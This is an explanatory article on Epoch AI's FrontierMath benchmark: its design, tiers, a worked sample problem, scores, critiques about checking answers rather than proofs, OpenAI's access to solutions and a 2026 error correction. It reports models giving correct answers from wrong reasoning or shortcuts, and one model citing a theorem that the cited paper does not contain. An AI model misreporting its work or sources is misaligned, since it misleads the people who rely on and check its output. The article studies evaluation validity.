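# FrontierMath as a measure of research-level reasoning in AI: Epoch AI's case and how it has held up

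## What FrontierMath is and what Epoch AI claims for it

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. It consists of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, and most would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that studies progress in AI, introduced it on 8 November 2024 with money from the AI developer OpenAI, and added a harder set of problems called Tier 4 in 2025. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, presented it as a significant step toward testing AI systems for research-level mathematical reasoning. The best models at the time solved about 2% of the problems, and by autumn 2026 the best solved more than 90%.

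### The older tests

Two math benchmarks from 2021 preceded FrontierMath. GSM8K, from OpenAI, has 8,500 word problems that a bright middle-school student can solve in two to eight steps. MATH, from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. Skuse describes how quickly models' scores rose on both in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. When MATH was released, the leading models scored about 5%, while an average PhD student in computer science scored about 40%. By 2024, OpenAI's o1 had reached 94.8% on MATH, and GPT-4 had already scored 92% on GSM8K. Researchers call this saturation. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) explains that once several models come close to a perfect score, a benchmark can no longer distinguish them.

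There was also some doubt about what the high scores meant. Both tests are public, and language models learn from enormous amounts of web text, so the test problems may have been in a model's training data. This is called contamination, and it may let the model recall an answer instead of working it out. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes an attempt to remove MATH problems from a training set by matching text, but acknowledges that such a filter misses reworded versions posted online. The researchers saw no clear signs of memorisation in their models' solutions but could not rule it out.

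Later experiments have made the worry about contamination more concrete, at least for smaller models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from China, only the first 40% of each MATH question, and it still answered 41.2% of them correctly. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports strong signs of memorised GSM8K text in four small open models, which disappeared after a minimal change to the wording. For *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers trained small models from scratch on data that included MATH test problems. Scores rose, then fell back to the baseline when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. These experiments don't measure how much leaked text helped the leading models of 2024, which were far larger, but they show that contamination can raise a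 score without any gain in mathematical ability. Epoch built FrontierMath with that danger in mind.

### Epoch's argument

Epoch's case starts from the nature of mathematics, which Besiroglu and colleagues say demands long chains of precise reasoning, with each step building exactly on the ones before. A mistake in one step usually makes the result wrong, so a correct result is evidence that every step was right, provided that the solver actually worked through the steps and did not reach the answer some other way. Much of FrontierMath's design is meant to prevent solvers from getting answers without that reasoning.

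The next premise is that a machine can check the answers. Tests in many other fields need human judgement or expensive trials, but a short script can compare a model's number with the correct one, so a test of hundreds of problems can be rerun for every new model. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which includes a problem-writer's account of the work, contrasts this with First Proof, a project whose batches hold ten problems because mathematicians need so much time to read and judge the full proofs.

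FrontierMath answers are checked automatically, so every problem must end in something a script can compare. In his blog post *FrontierMath*, the olympiad expert Evan Chen (vEnhance, 2024) explained why this is less limiting than it might seem. Olympiad problems are meant to require real insight, little computation once the insight arrives, and no specialist knowledge. FrontierMath problems also require insight, but they call for heavy computation and specialist knowledge. Contestants with pencil and paper cannot carry out a huge calculation, so olympiad problems with short answers tend to have answers that are easy to guess and hard to prove. An AI system with a programming tool can carry out the calculation, so implementing an algorithm can take the place of writing a proof. Chen called this an imperfect replacement but thought it allowed serious problems with checkable answers.

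Epoch relies on unpublished problems to guard against contamination. Epoch AI's job advertisement *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)* required that neither questions nor answers appear on the internet. This protection works only while the problems stay secret, and running the test exposes them to whoever hosts the model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the institute ran one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, through a separate hosting company for data security. Tier 4 contributors signed nondisclosure agreements and discussed problems only over the encrypted app Signal, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. Epoch has since taken a stricter approach in a separate benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), whose 68 problems were all unsolved when the institute chose them, so no solution existed to leak.

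Secrecy doesn't prevent lucky guesses, so Epoch also requires each problem to be "guessproof", meaning that a solver who skips the mathematical work should have less than a 1% chance of getting the answer. Answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, and reviewers look specifically for shortcuts. If every problem were at the 1% limit, a model that guessed on 300 of them would get three right on average, but most problems should be much harder to guess than that. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, each problem its author contributed had to have a single exact number of about twenty digits or more as its answer. The public samples in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* include shorter answers, such as 625,243,878,951 and 9811.

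Blind guessing is easier to prevent than guessing from partial work, in which a model may do less mathematics than the setter intended and infer the rest from a pattern. The paper that accompanied the launch, as quoted in Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills*, acknowledged that a few simple simulations were enough for an accurate guess on one problem that a model answered correctly. The paper argued that such tricks could not work on most of the problems because overall scores were very low. That argument was sound in 2024, but it depended on scores staying low.

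The last premise concerns difficulty. Scores on GSM8K and MATH had no room left to rise. Epoch expected that problems that take specialists hours or days would leave room to measure models' progress for a long time, and Besiroglu and colleagues predicted that the benchmark would become more valuable as AI advanced.

### From draft to score

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the original problems, including professors, Fields medallists and people who set questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. According to the job advertisement, writers produced original questions, reviewed one another's for originality, difficulty and correctness, and tried out existing AI systems to learn what they could do. Expert reviewers then checked each problem for errors and ambiguities and assessed its difficulty rating. Epoch also sent a random subsample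 through a second review, which found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the current test procedure. The model receives one problem and the type of answer to return, such as an integer or a symbolic expression. It can reason in text and run Python code, with libraries for symbolic algebra, finite fields and high-precision arithmetic. Each run of the code can last up to 30 seconds, and nothing carries over from one run to the next. Each attempt is limited to 1,000,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At 660,000 tokens, the software requires the model to submit whatever answer it has.

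A submission is a Python function called answer() that takes no input and returns the result. The function may do some computing, as long as it finishes within 30 seconds. A correct result earns 1 point, and a wrong or missing one earns 0. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), which republishes the scores, describes this as all-or-nothing scoring. The prompt tells the model to explain its reasoning before it submits, but the explanation doesn't affect the score.

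In November 2025 Epoch AI raised FrontierMath's token limit tenfold because models kept reaching it. The current software also differs from the code used for the first published results. A rise in scores since 2024 therefore reflects better models and, to an unknown degree, more tokens to work with.

### The tiers

Epoch sorts the problems into four tiers. Tiers 1–3 form the base set, which had 300 problems at first and has had 295 since corrections in June 2026. Tier 4 began with 50 problems and now has 43. Twelve problems across the two sets are public, and Epoch bases its headline scores on the rest, which are private.

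The sorting is based on three ratings for each problem, as Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* reports, citing Elliot Glazer, the mathematician who worked on the benchmark at Epoch. *Background* is the knowledge a solver needs, from advanced high school up to research specialism. *Creativity* is the number of hours an expert would need to find the key ideas. *Execution* is the number of hours it would then take to compute the answer. A problem can be hard in one of these ways and easy in the others. This matters a good deal for AI, because a language model has read more mathematics than any person and can use a computer for long calculations. Creativity is the rating closest to what people usually mean by research ability.

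Epoch AI has changed which FrontierMath problems it calls "research-level". In 2025 its *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* described Tier 1 as roughly undergraduate level, Tier 2 as graduate and Tier 3 as research, with shares of 20%, 40% and 40%. (An earlier version of the benchmark had 25%, 50% and 25%.) Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* now describes the top of the base set as exploratory problems that suit an advanced graduate student, and uses "research-level" only for Tier 4. *Calabi-Yau at 50* puts Tiers 1–3 lower still, at advanced undergraduate and beginning graduate level. The term covered two-fifths of the base set in early 2025 and covers none of it today, so a claim that a model solves research-level FrontierMath problems means different things depending on its date.

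### A problem from the inside

One public sample, which Epoch AI rates "High-Medium", the second hardest of five grades, illustrates these rules. It concerns a polynomial p of degree 19 and all pairs of complex numbers (x, y) for which p(x) = p(y). These pairs form a curve. The line x = y is always one piece of the curve, and for a typical polynomial the rest is a single piece. The solver must construct a p for which the curve breaks into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. The polynomial must also be odd (only odd powers of x appear), have real coefficients, begin with x¹⁹ and contain the term −19x, which leaves only one candidate. The solver then submits the value of p(19).

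The polynomial that works is a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial, also called a Dickson polynomial. A simple rule builds the whole family:

D₀ = 2, D₁ = x, and Dₙ = x·Dₙ₋₁ − Dₙ₋₂.

This gives D₂ = x² − 2, D₃ = x³ − 3x, and so on. If x is written as t + 1/t, then Dₙ(x) equals tⁿ + 1/tⁿ. Multiplying t by any n-th root of 1 leaves tⁿ unchanged, so many values of y satisfy Dₙ(y) = Dₙ(x). In the smallest interesting case, D₃(x) − D₃(y) factors into (x − y)(x² + xy + y² − 3), a line and one curved piece. For degree 19, the same reasoning gives ten pieces, the line x = y and nine curved ones.

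Showing that no other polynomial qualifies is much harder. Epoch's solution tracks how the 19 solutions of p(x) = z change places as z travels round loops in the complex plane. Each piece of the curve corresponds to a set of pairs of solutions that these permutations can carry to one another. If there are three or more pieces, the permutations cannot carry every pair of distinct solutions to every other such pair, and a theorem that William Burnside published in 1911 then limits the group of permutations to at most 19 × 18 = 342 members. A counting formula from geometry leaves two possibilities. One is essentially x¹⁹, which the problem's wording excludes because its curve consists of 19 straight lines. The other is the Chebyshev polynomial, and the conditions on the coefficients fix its scale, so p = D₁₉.

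After that the arithmetic is easy. Starting from 2 and 19, the rule gives 359, then 6,802, then 128,879, and after eighteen steps it reaches

D₁₉(19) = 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179,

or about 1.88 × 10²⁴. Nobody hits a 25-digit number by chance, and in that sense the problem is guessproof. But a solver who merely suspects that Chebyshev polynomials are the right family can skip Burnside's theorem and everything around it. The problem statement even contains a hint, since −19 is exactly the coefficient of x in D₁₉. A few lines of code then produce the number, and the grader gives it the same single point that it would give to someone who had proved the whole result.

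### The first scores

For the launch in November 2024, Epoch tested six models, giving them ample time to think and a Python environment for trying out ideas. None solved more than 2% of the problems. Live Science reported scores of 2% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1% for OpenAI's o1-preview, o1-mini and GPT-4o, and zero for xAI's Grok-2 Beta. The order of the six means little. A version of the benchmark from later that month had 180 problems, so 2% was probably three or four correct answers, and the researchers cautioned that one lucky success could change a model's rank. At launch, FrontierMath separated models no better than a saturated test does, because all six scored close to zero.

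The most quoted comments on the difficulty of FrontierMath's research-level problems come from two Fields medallists who had looked at some of them. Terence Tao called them "extremely challenging". He thought that, without a real expert in the area, the only way to solve them in the near term would be to have a semi-expert, such as a graduate student in a related field, perhaps working with a modern AI and a lot of algebra software. Timothy Gowers said that the ones he saw were outside his area, that he had no idea how to solve them, and that they seemed to be at a different level from IMO problems. These remarks do not apply to the undergraduate-level problems in Tier 1.

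Besiroglu and colleagues wrote that the low scores revealed a gap between current AI and the collective ability of the mathematical community, which far exceeds that of any one mathematician. Some of the press concluded more than the scores could support. Scientific American wrote that they showed that the models "lacked the ability to reason", but a low score doesn't show that, since Gowers would also get one.

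Epoch AI also cautioned, in an article based on interviews with Tao, Gowers and two other mathematicians, that solving FrontierMath problems was "not quite the same as constructing original proofs". In 2025 it added that the benchmark mainly tests whether AI systems can reason mathematically, and that its questions do not directly represent actual research.

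## Does a correct final answer show research-level reasoning?

No FrontierMath problem requires a proof, which is most of what research mathematicians produce. The fullest argument that this undermines the scores is *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a March 2025 blog post. Its author, an IMO silver medallist from Hungary, worked at the European AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. He liked Epoch's work and had high hopes for the benchmark until he tried OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which the company had reported solved 32% of FrontierMath using a Python tool. To the best of his knowledge, o3-mini could not solve a single recent IMO problem, and it did somewhat worse on Hungarian school competitions than he had in ninth grade.

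### Numbers and proofs

In one problem, a grasshopper jumps about on the positive integers and visits each exactly once. The question is whether the lengths of its jumps can also include every positive integer exactly once. Five Hungarian pupils in eighth and ninth grade solved this, but o3-mini got it wrong every time. The answer is yes. The grasshopper repeats four moves forever: it leaps far to the right, jumps back to the smallest number it has missed, leaps out again even farther, and then makes the shortest jump it has not yet used. If it always leaps far enough, it covers every number and every length without repeating any. The proof requires an idea, but no computation and hardly any background. FrontierMath could not include the problem in this form, because anyone can guess "yes".

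The author argued that contests with numerical answers usually reward other skills. He gave the example of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which allows about 12 minutes per problem and on which o3-mini did very well. He wrote that someone who has seen enough similar problems almost always spots the main idea, and that the difficulty lies in calculating correctly. He thought a problem with a numerical answer could in principle demand as much creativity as a proof, but he had helped select such problems for competitions and found that creative ones were surprisingly hard to make. He suspected that many FrontierMath problems had also turned out to need few ideas. In OpenAI's tests, o3-mini solved 28% of Tier 3 problems, barely less than its overall score, which suggests that the tiers made little difference to it. Epoch's own tests weaken that evidence, because o3-mini did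 much better on Tier 1 than on the harder tiers.

He also complained that outsiders could not tell what a score meant. If the next model reached 60%, it might have begun to reason like a researcher, or it might just have solved more of the problems that needed few ideas. Most readers lack the background to judge the public samples, and the other problems are secret. He had found a mistake in the first public sample within five minutes, four months after Epoch published it, and apparently nobody had reported it. Even Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, had misread the scores. When OpenAI announced that a larger model, o3, had scored 25%, Glazer told him that he expected it to "crush the IMO".

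Glazer replied in the comments that Epoch had measured only 11% for the publicly available o3-mini, and that he knew of no public way to reproduce OpenAI's 32%. He had read the reasoning from the high-scoring run and said it was extremely long, with the model fairly good at catching its own errors and backtracking. So o3-mini failed the school problems under different conditions from those in which it scored 32%. The correction is fair, but a model that solves 11% of FrontierMath and fails ninth-grade proofs is still much better at one kind of mathematics than at the other.

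Glazer largely agreed with his critic about secrecy. He wasn't sure that keeping the problems private was worth having to explain the results indirectly, and he wondered about collecting new problems in batches, testing every model on each batch at the same time, and then publishing the problems.

The contributor who had written the faulty sample said in the same discussion that FrontierMath problems varied greatly in how easily a solver could guess the answer. He had treated guessproofness as a critical constraint, but Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician who also contributed, had written that he did not fully absorb the requirement. If some writers applied the 1% rule strictly and others did not, two models with the same score may have done quite different amounts of mathematics.

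### A human yardstick

Having people take the test can help us interpret the percentages. In 2025 Epoch AI held a competition at MIT for about forty exceptional undergraduates and specialists with graduate training. Eight teams of four or five had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. They could use the internet and write code, but not use generative AI. Epoch wanted to compare reasoning more than knowledge, so it chose seven problems that a strong undergraduate could understand and sixteen that suited the specialists' fields. It compared the teams with OpenAI's o4-mini at its medium setting.

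| | The 23 problems | Reweighted to match the full benchmark | Measured on the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 30% | – |
| At least one of the eight teams | 35% | 52% | – |
| o4-mini-medium | 22% | about 37% | 19% |

The average team score probably understates what people can do, because no team had specialists in all four advanced fields. The 35% figure probably overstates it, because people had eight attempts at each problem and the model had only one. Epoch estimated human performance at 20–30% on these problems and 30–50% on the full benchmark.

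That last step is unreliable because the competition had so few problems. Tier 3 made up 70% of the competition but 40% of the benchmark, so Epoch weighted the success rate in each tier by that tier's share of the benchmark. The same calculation gives o4-mini 37%, nearly twice the 19% it scored on the benchmark. Three of the 23 problems came from Tier 2 and make up 40% of the reweighted score, so each is worth about 13 percentage points. The model's five correct answers come to 37% only if two of them were in Tier 2, and those two account for 27 of the 37 points. Epoch also suspected that the Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems in the competition were easier than most in their tiers. If the method inflated the human figures by the same factor, the range would be roughly 15–27%. But people might have done much better with more time. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who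 answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite one.

The competition gave outsiders a rough comparison between the model and people, but it could not resolve the objection about proofs because Epoch scored both only on their final answers. Epoch acknowledged that the result did not show how the model reached its answers or whether it was guessing.

### Making harder problems

By April 2025 o4-mini could solve about a fifth of the base set. Epoch responded with Tier 4, a set of problems from professional mathematicians. These can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Scientific American reported that Epoch paid $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini could not solve. Many mathematicians didn't know the institute and ignored its requests or doubted that they were genuine, so in May 2025 it invited thirty to a weekend meeting in Berkeley and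 also paid each of them $1,500 to take part.

The best account of the weekend is *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update*, by the mathematician Aravind Asok (2025). The participants split into groups by field and spent most of the first day trying draft problems on the models. Sometimes a model gave the right answer, but its displayed reasoning showed that it had solved a much simpler related problem that happened to have the same answer. Asok wrote that in an exam this would be "getting the right answer for the wrong reason" and would earn a failing grade. The participants used what they learned to make their problems harder to guess. This removed the shortcuts that the models of May 2025 could find, but it could not ensure that later models wouldn't find others.

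Press coverage made the meeting sound like a decisive win for AI, but Asok's account is more measured. Ken Ono, a number theorist who helped lead the meeting and consulted for Epoch, told Scientific American that he gave o4-mini a good PhD-level problem that experts would recognise as an open question, and watched it produce a correct solution in about ten minutes. By the end, the group had found ten problems that the model could not solve. According to Asok, the models searched the literature well and applied standard methods in combinatorics, but failed on problems that took several steps and some ingenuity, even with hints. Topologists saw no aptitude for geometric reasoning. In algebraic geometry, a model might respond differently to the same problem when it was stated in terms of rings instead of shapes, although specialists move easily between the two.

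Asok also reported that most participants did not consider the problems they were writing to be research problems. Researchers often don't know the answer in advance, or whether it can be computed, and part of their work is deciding which questions deserve study. One geometer found it quite difficult to write anything interesting under Epoch's rules, which required an answer that couldn't be guessed and scripts that could compute it in under an hour. Many participants said openly that solving their problems would not show that a model had understanding. Their doubts carry more weight than an outside critic's because they had seen the problems and wanted the project to succeed.

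### What the problem authors saw

Epoch has sent many of the models' solutions to the people who wrote the problems, who can read the explanations that the grader ignores. Their reactions are the best evidence of what kinds of solutions make up the scores. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports several from January 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 31% of the set. Joel Hass, a topologist, suggested a harder version of his problem, and the model solved that too. Ono generally approved of the solution to his problem but found the written explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. Jay Pantone, who works on combinatorics, judged the solutions to his two problems valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. A mathematician whose problem no model had solved thought the models failed because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it.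 When he met the problem in his own research, he had to attempt that proof and found that the truth was subtler.

A later case is harder to classify. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a Tier 4 problem that only GPT-5.4 Pro had solved. The model appeared to have skipped much of the intended work by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author hadn't known about. Epoch allows models to search the web, and finding an obscure paper that solves much of a problem is a valuable research skill. But the author had designed the problem to test whether a solver could do that work without help.

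Epoch AI had already encountered this difficulty in October 2025, in *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. Google commissioned the review, and Epoch kept editorial control. Deep Think scored 29% on Tiers 1–3 and 10% on Tier 4, both records at the time. Epoch explained that knowledge can partly replace creativity, because a solver who knows more of the literature has less to invent. One contributor believed that a formula behind his problem had never appeared anywhere, until a model found it in slides he had written and forgotten.

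The review also compared Deep Think's results with the authors' ratings of their problems, on a scale from 1 to 5. The model did worse on problems that needed more background knowledge (a correlation of −0.22) and more precise execution (−0.24). Creativity made little difference (−0.09, which could be chance). Epoch concluded that the model's progress came from better knowledge and more accurate computation, and that it was unclear how well FrontierMath tested creativity. Another possible reading is that Deep Think was creative enough for any of the problems. All three correlations are weak, and even the strongest accounts for only about 6% of the variation, so the ratings are poor predictors of which problems a model will solve.

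Other parts of the review support Epoch's interpretation. On a variant of one public sample problem, Deep Think sometimes computed small cases, guessed a general formula from them and got the right answer from it. Epoch says that this tactic works less well on the real problems than on the sample. Epoch also gave Deep Think a 2024 IMO problem ten times. The task is to find how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a board with hidden monsters, and the surprising answer is 3. Deep Think gave that answer four times, so a grader that checked only final answers would have given it 40%, but its reasoning was completely wrong each time. The problem had been public before the model's training ended, so the model may have remembered the answer.

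Some reactions were more favorable. Jonathan Novak, whose Tier 4 problem no other developer's model had solved, wrote that Deep Think's approach was "identical to what I had in mind". Dan Romik, a number theorist who tried the model on his own work, found it resourceful but thought it lacked the originality of a good human mathematician.

### When people grade the proofs

The claim that models could compute but not prove did not hold for long. In July 2025, four months after the blog post, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 of 42 points at the IMO, a gold-medal score. Models from Google and the start-up Harmonic reached the same level. An OpenAI researcher behind the result told Scientific American that earlier reasoning models had been very good at tasks that are easy to verify, such as problems with one correct number. This would explain o3-mini's lopsided results.

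Epoch AI was not very impressed by the models' gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). All the gold-medal models solved the same five problems, which were easy to medium by IMO standards, and Epoch argued that existing systems were already close to that level. None of these models scored a point on the sixth problem, which was extremely hard. Litt pointed out that IMO contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years.

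First Proof comes much closer to research. Mathematicians contribute ten problems from their own work that they have solved but not published. Each system has 24 hours to write proofs without human help, and about thirty specialists grade them without knowing which system wrote which. The organisers publish everything afterwards, including the problems and the referees' reports, much as Glazer suggested for FrontierMath.

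*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of a round with four systems in June. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced an acceptable proof. On a problem about random processes, one system found a correct argument that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. But the referees repeatedly noticed that AI solutions explained routine steps in great detail and skipped over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". On a geometry problem by Larry Guth, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited one of Guth's earlier papers for a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. A test that checks only final answers cannot catch this kind of mistake if the invented theorem is true.

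The systems did better in the third batch, which First Proof (2026) published on 14 October. ProofCouncil, an academic team's software that calls several commercial models, solved nine of the ten problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven with one prompt per problem. Every problem was solved by at least one system. Both totals are two higher than the corresponding ones in June, though *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions against pooling the two batches, because the problems and the grading rules had changed. The new rules deducted marks for wrong solutions, to encourage systems to leave blank any problem they could not solve. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the other scores. MerLean, another academic system, solved four, and Anthropic's Siege solved three and declined to answer five. Humanize, which runs on a model anyone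 can download, solved none.

These results answer much of the objection from March 2025. The best systems can now write correct proofs of new research results, at least when the known proof is no more than 12 pages long. In the same month, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented a broad range of new results from an internal model, including some computer-checkable proofs. Graded proofs were needed to establish that models had this ability, because FrontierMath scores don't measure it. In early 2025 a model could solve problems from FrontierMath's research tier and still fail at school-level proofs. The two abilities have since improved together, so a high score now tends to go with skill at writing proofs, although a single correct answer is still little evidence of how the model found it.

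The October referees also graded citations and exposition, which FrontierMath does not measure. They judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition. Price also matters, and ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra's.

Even First Proof tests only part of research, because it gives AI systems a precise statement that a mathematician has already found worth proving. Abouzaid and his co-organisers consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as writing proofs, and they wrote in June that they had no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can find them.

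## Can the scores be trusted? OpenAI's access and errors in the problems

A FrontierMath score is good evidence of reasoning only if the model had not already seen the solutions and the official answers are right. Both conditions came into doubt. In December 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and a month later that it owned the problems. In 2026 a review led Epoch to correct or remove 42% of the problems.

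### OpenAI's role

Epoch did not mention OpenAI when it launched the benchmark in November 2024. It acknowledged OpenAI on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced its model o3 and a FrontierMath score of about 25%. In January 2025, after complaints online, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the statements and solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch was preparing to withhold. Epoch could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November launch but got an answer only in time for the o3 announcement.

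Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know any of this. An Effective Altruism Forum user, bruce, who collected statements from both sides, recorded an allegation that Epoch did not actively tell contributors about the funding before 20 December, because of its nondisclosure agreements, or afterwards, when the agreements had lapsed. Contributors who had promised to keep their problems secret had little reason to suspect that an AI company would receive the solutions, so anyone who objected to helping such a company had no chance to refuse.

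Epoch apologised. It conceded that its contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and that its communication with them "should have been more systematic and transparent". It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part.

The contributors' grievance would stand even if OpenAI had never opened the files, but whether the scores can be trusted depends on what the company did with them. According to the statements that bruce collected, Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use the problems in training. That would not rule out subtler uses, such as testing several versions of a model on the problems and keeping whichever does best. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a forum post by a supporter of Epoch, asked for confirmation that OpenAI had used the set only for a single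 evaluation run.

An OpenAI researcher denied both kinds of use. He wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". He said it had downloaded the problems long after finalizing the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this denial, and it covers only o1 and o3. OpenAI has released several generations of models since.

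### Why OpenAI's scores were higher

Epoch's own tests added to the suspicion. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reported that the model OpenAI released in April 2025 scored lower in Epoch's test than the company had originally stated. Much of the gap had an innocent explanation. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* points out that OpenAI's December chart included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's result. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and product use.

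The gap for o3-mini, 32% in OpenAI's test against 11% in Epoch AI's, is harder to explain. Epoch says OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and token budget), let the model compute for longer, or tested it on different problems. Epoch used 290 problems, while OpenAI may have used an earlier version of the benchmark with 180. In a comment quoted in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch said it lacked "full insight into their methods".

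The choice of problems cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 11% on 290 problems is about 32 correct answers. Even if all 32 were among OpenAI's 180 problems, o3-mini would have scored only 18% on those. The scaffold and computing time probably account for most of the rest, which fits the very long reasoning that Glazer saw in the high-scoring run. But a bigger token budget alone may not be enough. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5's score rose only from 25% to 29% when Epoch gave it ten times the usual budget.

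Leaked solutions don't explain this gap well. If o3-mini had memorised the answers, it should have reproduced them in Epoch's test too, since many of the problems were the same. But leakage could still have raised both scores, and Epoch could only check this with problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have.

### The held-out test

In January 2025 Epoch was still developing its held-out set. Besiroglu had written as if the set already existed, and Glazer corrected him. Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but he said that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out set.

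Epoch AI later specified which problems and solutions OpenAI had. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had all 290 private problems and the solutions to 237 of them, while Epoch held out the other 53 solutions. In Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions, and Epoch held out the other 20 problems and their solutions. "Private" here means only that Epoch has not published the problems. A commenter on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* admitted to confusing the private set with the held-out one at first.

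If a model has learned from leaked solutions, it should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI holds. Epoch has published this comparison for two OpenAI models, both on v1, the version of the benchmark before the corrections of June 2026:

| Model and problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out | Fisher's exact test, two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% (123 of 237) | 42% (22 of 53) | about 0.2 |
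| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% (7 of 28) | 55% (11 of 20) | about 0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) | about 0.03 |

The last column shows how surprising each split would be if OpenAI's access made no difference. In the second row, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 problems. If those 18 successes fell at random across the groups of 28 and 20 problems, a split at least as unlikely as the real one would occur about 7% of the time.

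On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI holds, as leakage would predict. The difference could easily be chance, but with only 53 held-out problems, the true advantage could be anywhere from about −4 to +25 percentage points. If the 42% score on the held-out problems is the model's real ability, access added 8 points to its overall score of 50%. The result rules out the possibility that the model had memorised all 237 solutions OpenAI holds, because it would then have solved nearly all of those problems, and it failed on almost half.

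Tier 4 shows the reverse by a wide margin. Epoch AI summed up the GPT-5.2 Pro result as "no evidence of over-fitting". An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed the same tendency, solving eight problems over two runs, including five that Epoch AI had held out. These results are not independent, because related models attempted the same 48 problems. Access to solutions is very unlikely to make a model worse, so the likeliest explanation is that the 20 held-out problems are easier or contain fewer errors. That difference could hide a modest benefit from leakage among the other 28. Besiroglu and colleagues state that Epoch AI chose the withheld solutions in the base set at random, which makes the comparison on Tiers 1–3 fairer, although its result is less reassuring.

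Models from other companies would make a good control. If a model whose developer never had the solutions also did much better on the 20 held-out problems, those problems must be easier. Other companies' models have already done very well without access. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's model beat OpenAI's on Tier 4 after the corrections.

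None of these comparisons can detect whether OpenAI used the problems more subtly, to choose between versions of a model. A version chosen for its higher FrontierMath score would tend to be better at this kind of mathematics in general, so it would do better on the held-out problems too. Its higher score would reflect a real ability, though perhaps a narrower one than the score suggests.

### How many problems were wrong

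Epoch expected some errors from the start. The estimate from the second review was 1 faulty problem in 20. Besiroglu and colleagues called this comparable to the error rates of other major benchmarks, such as the image collection ImageNet, and promised more review and larger rewards for reporting errors. In October 2025 Epoch AI gave its original estimate of the error rate as 7%. It knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious when it estimated how many problems were out of reach for current models.

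These figures were far too low. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. It released a corrected version, v2, on 12 June. In Tiers 1–3, it corrected 123 problems and removed 5. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7. These 147 problems made up 42% of the original 350. The rate was similar in the two sets (43% and 38%), but Tier 4 problems were harder to repair, and Epoch AI removed more than a third of the faulty ones.

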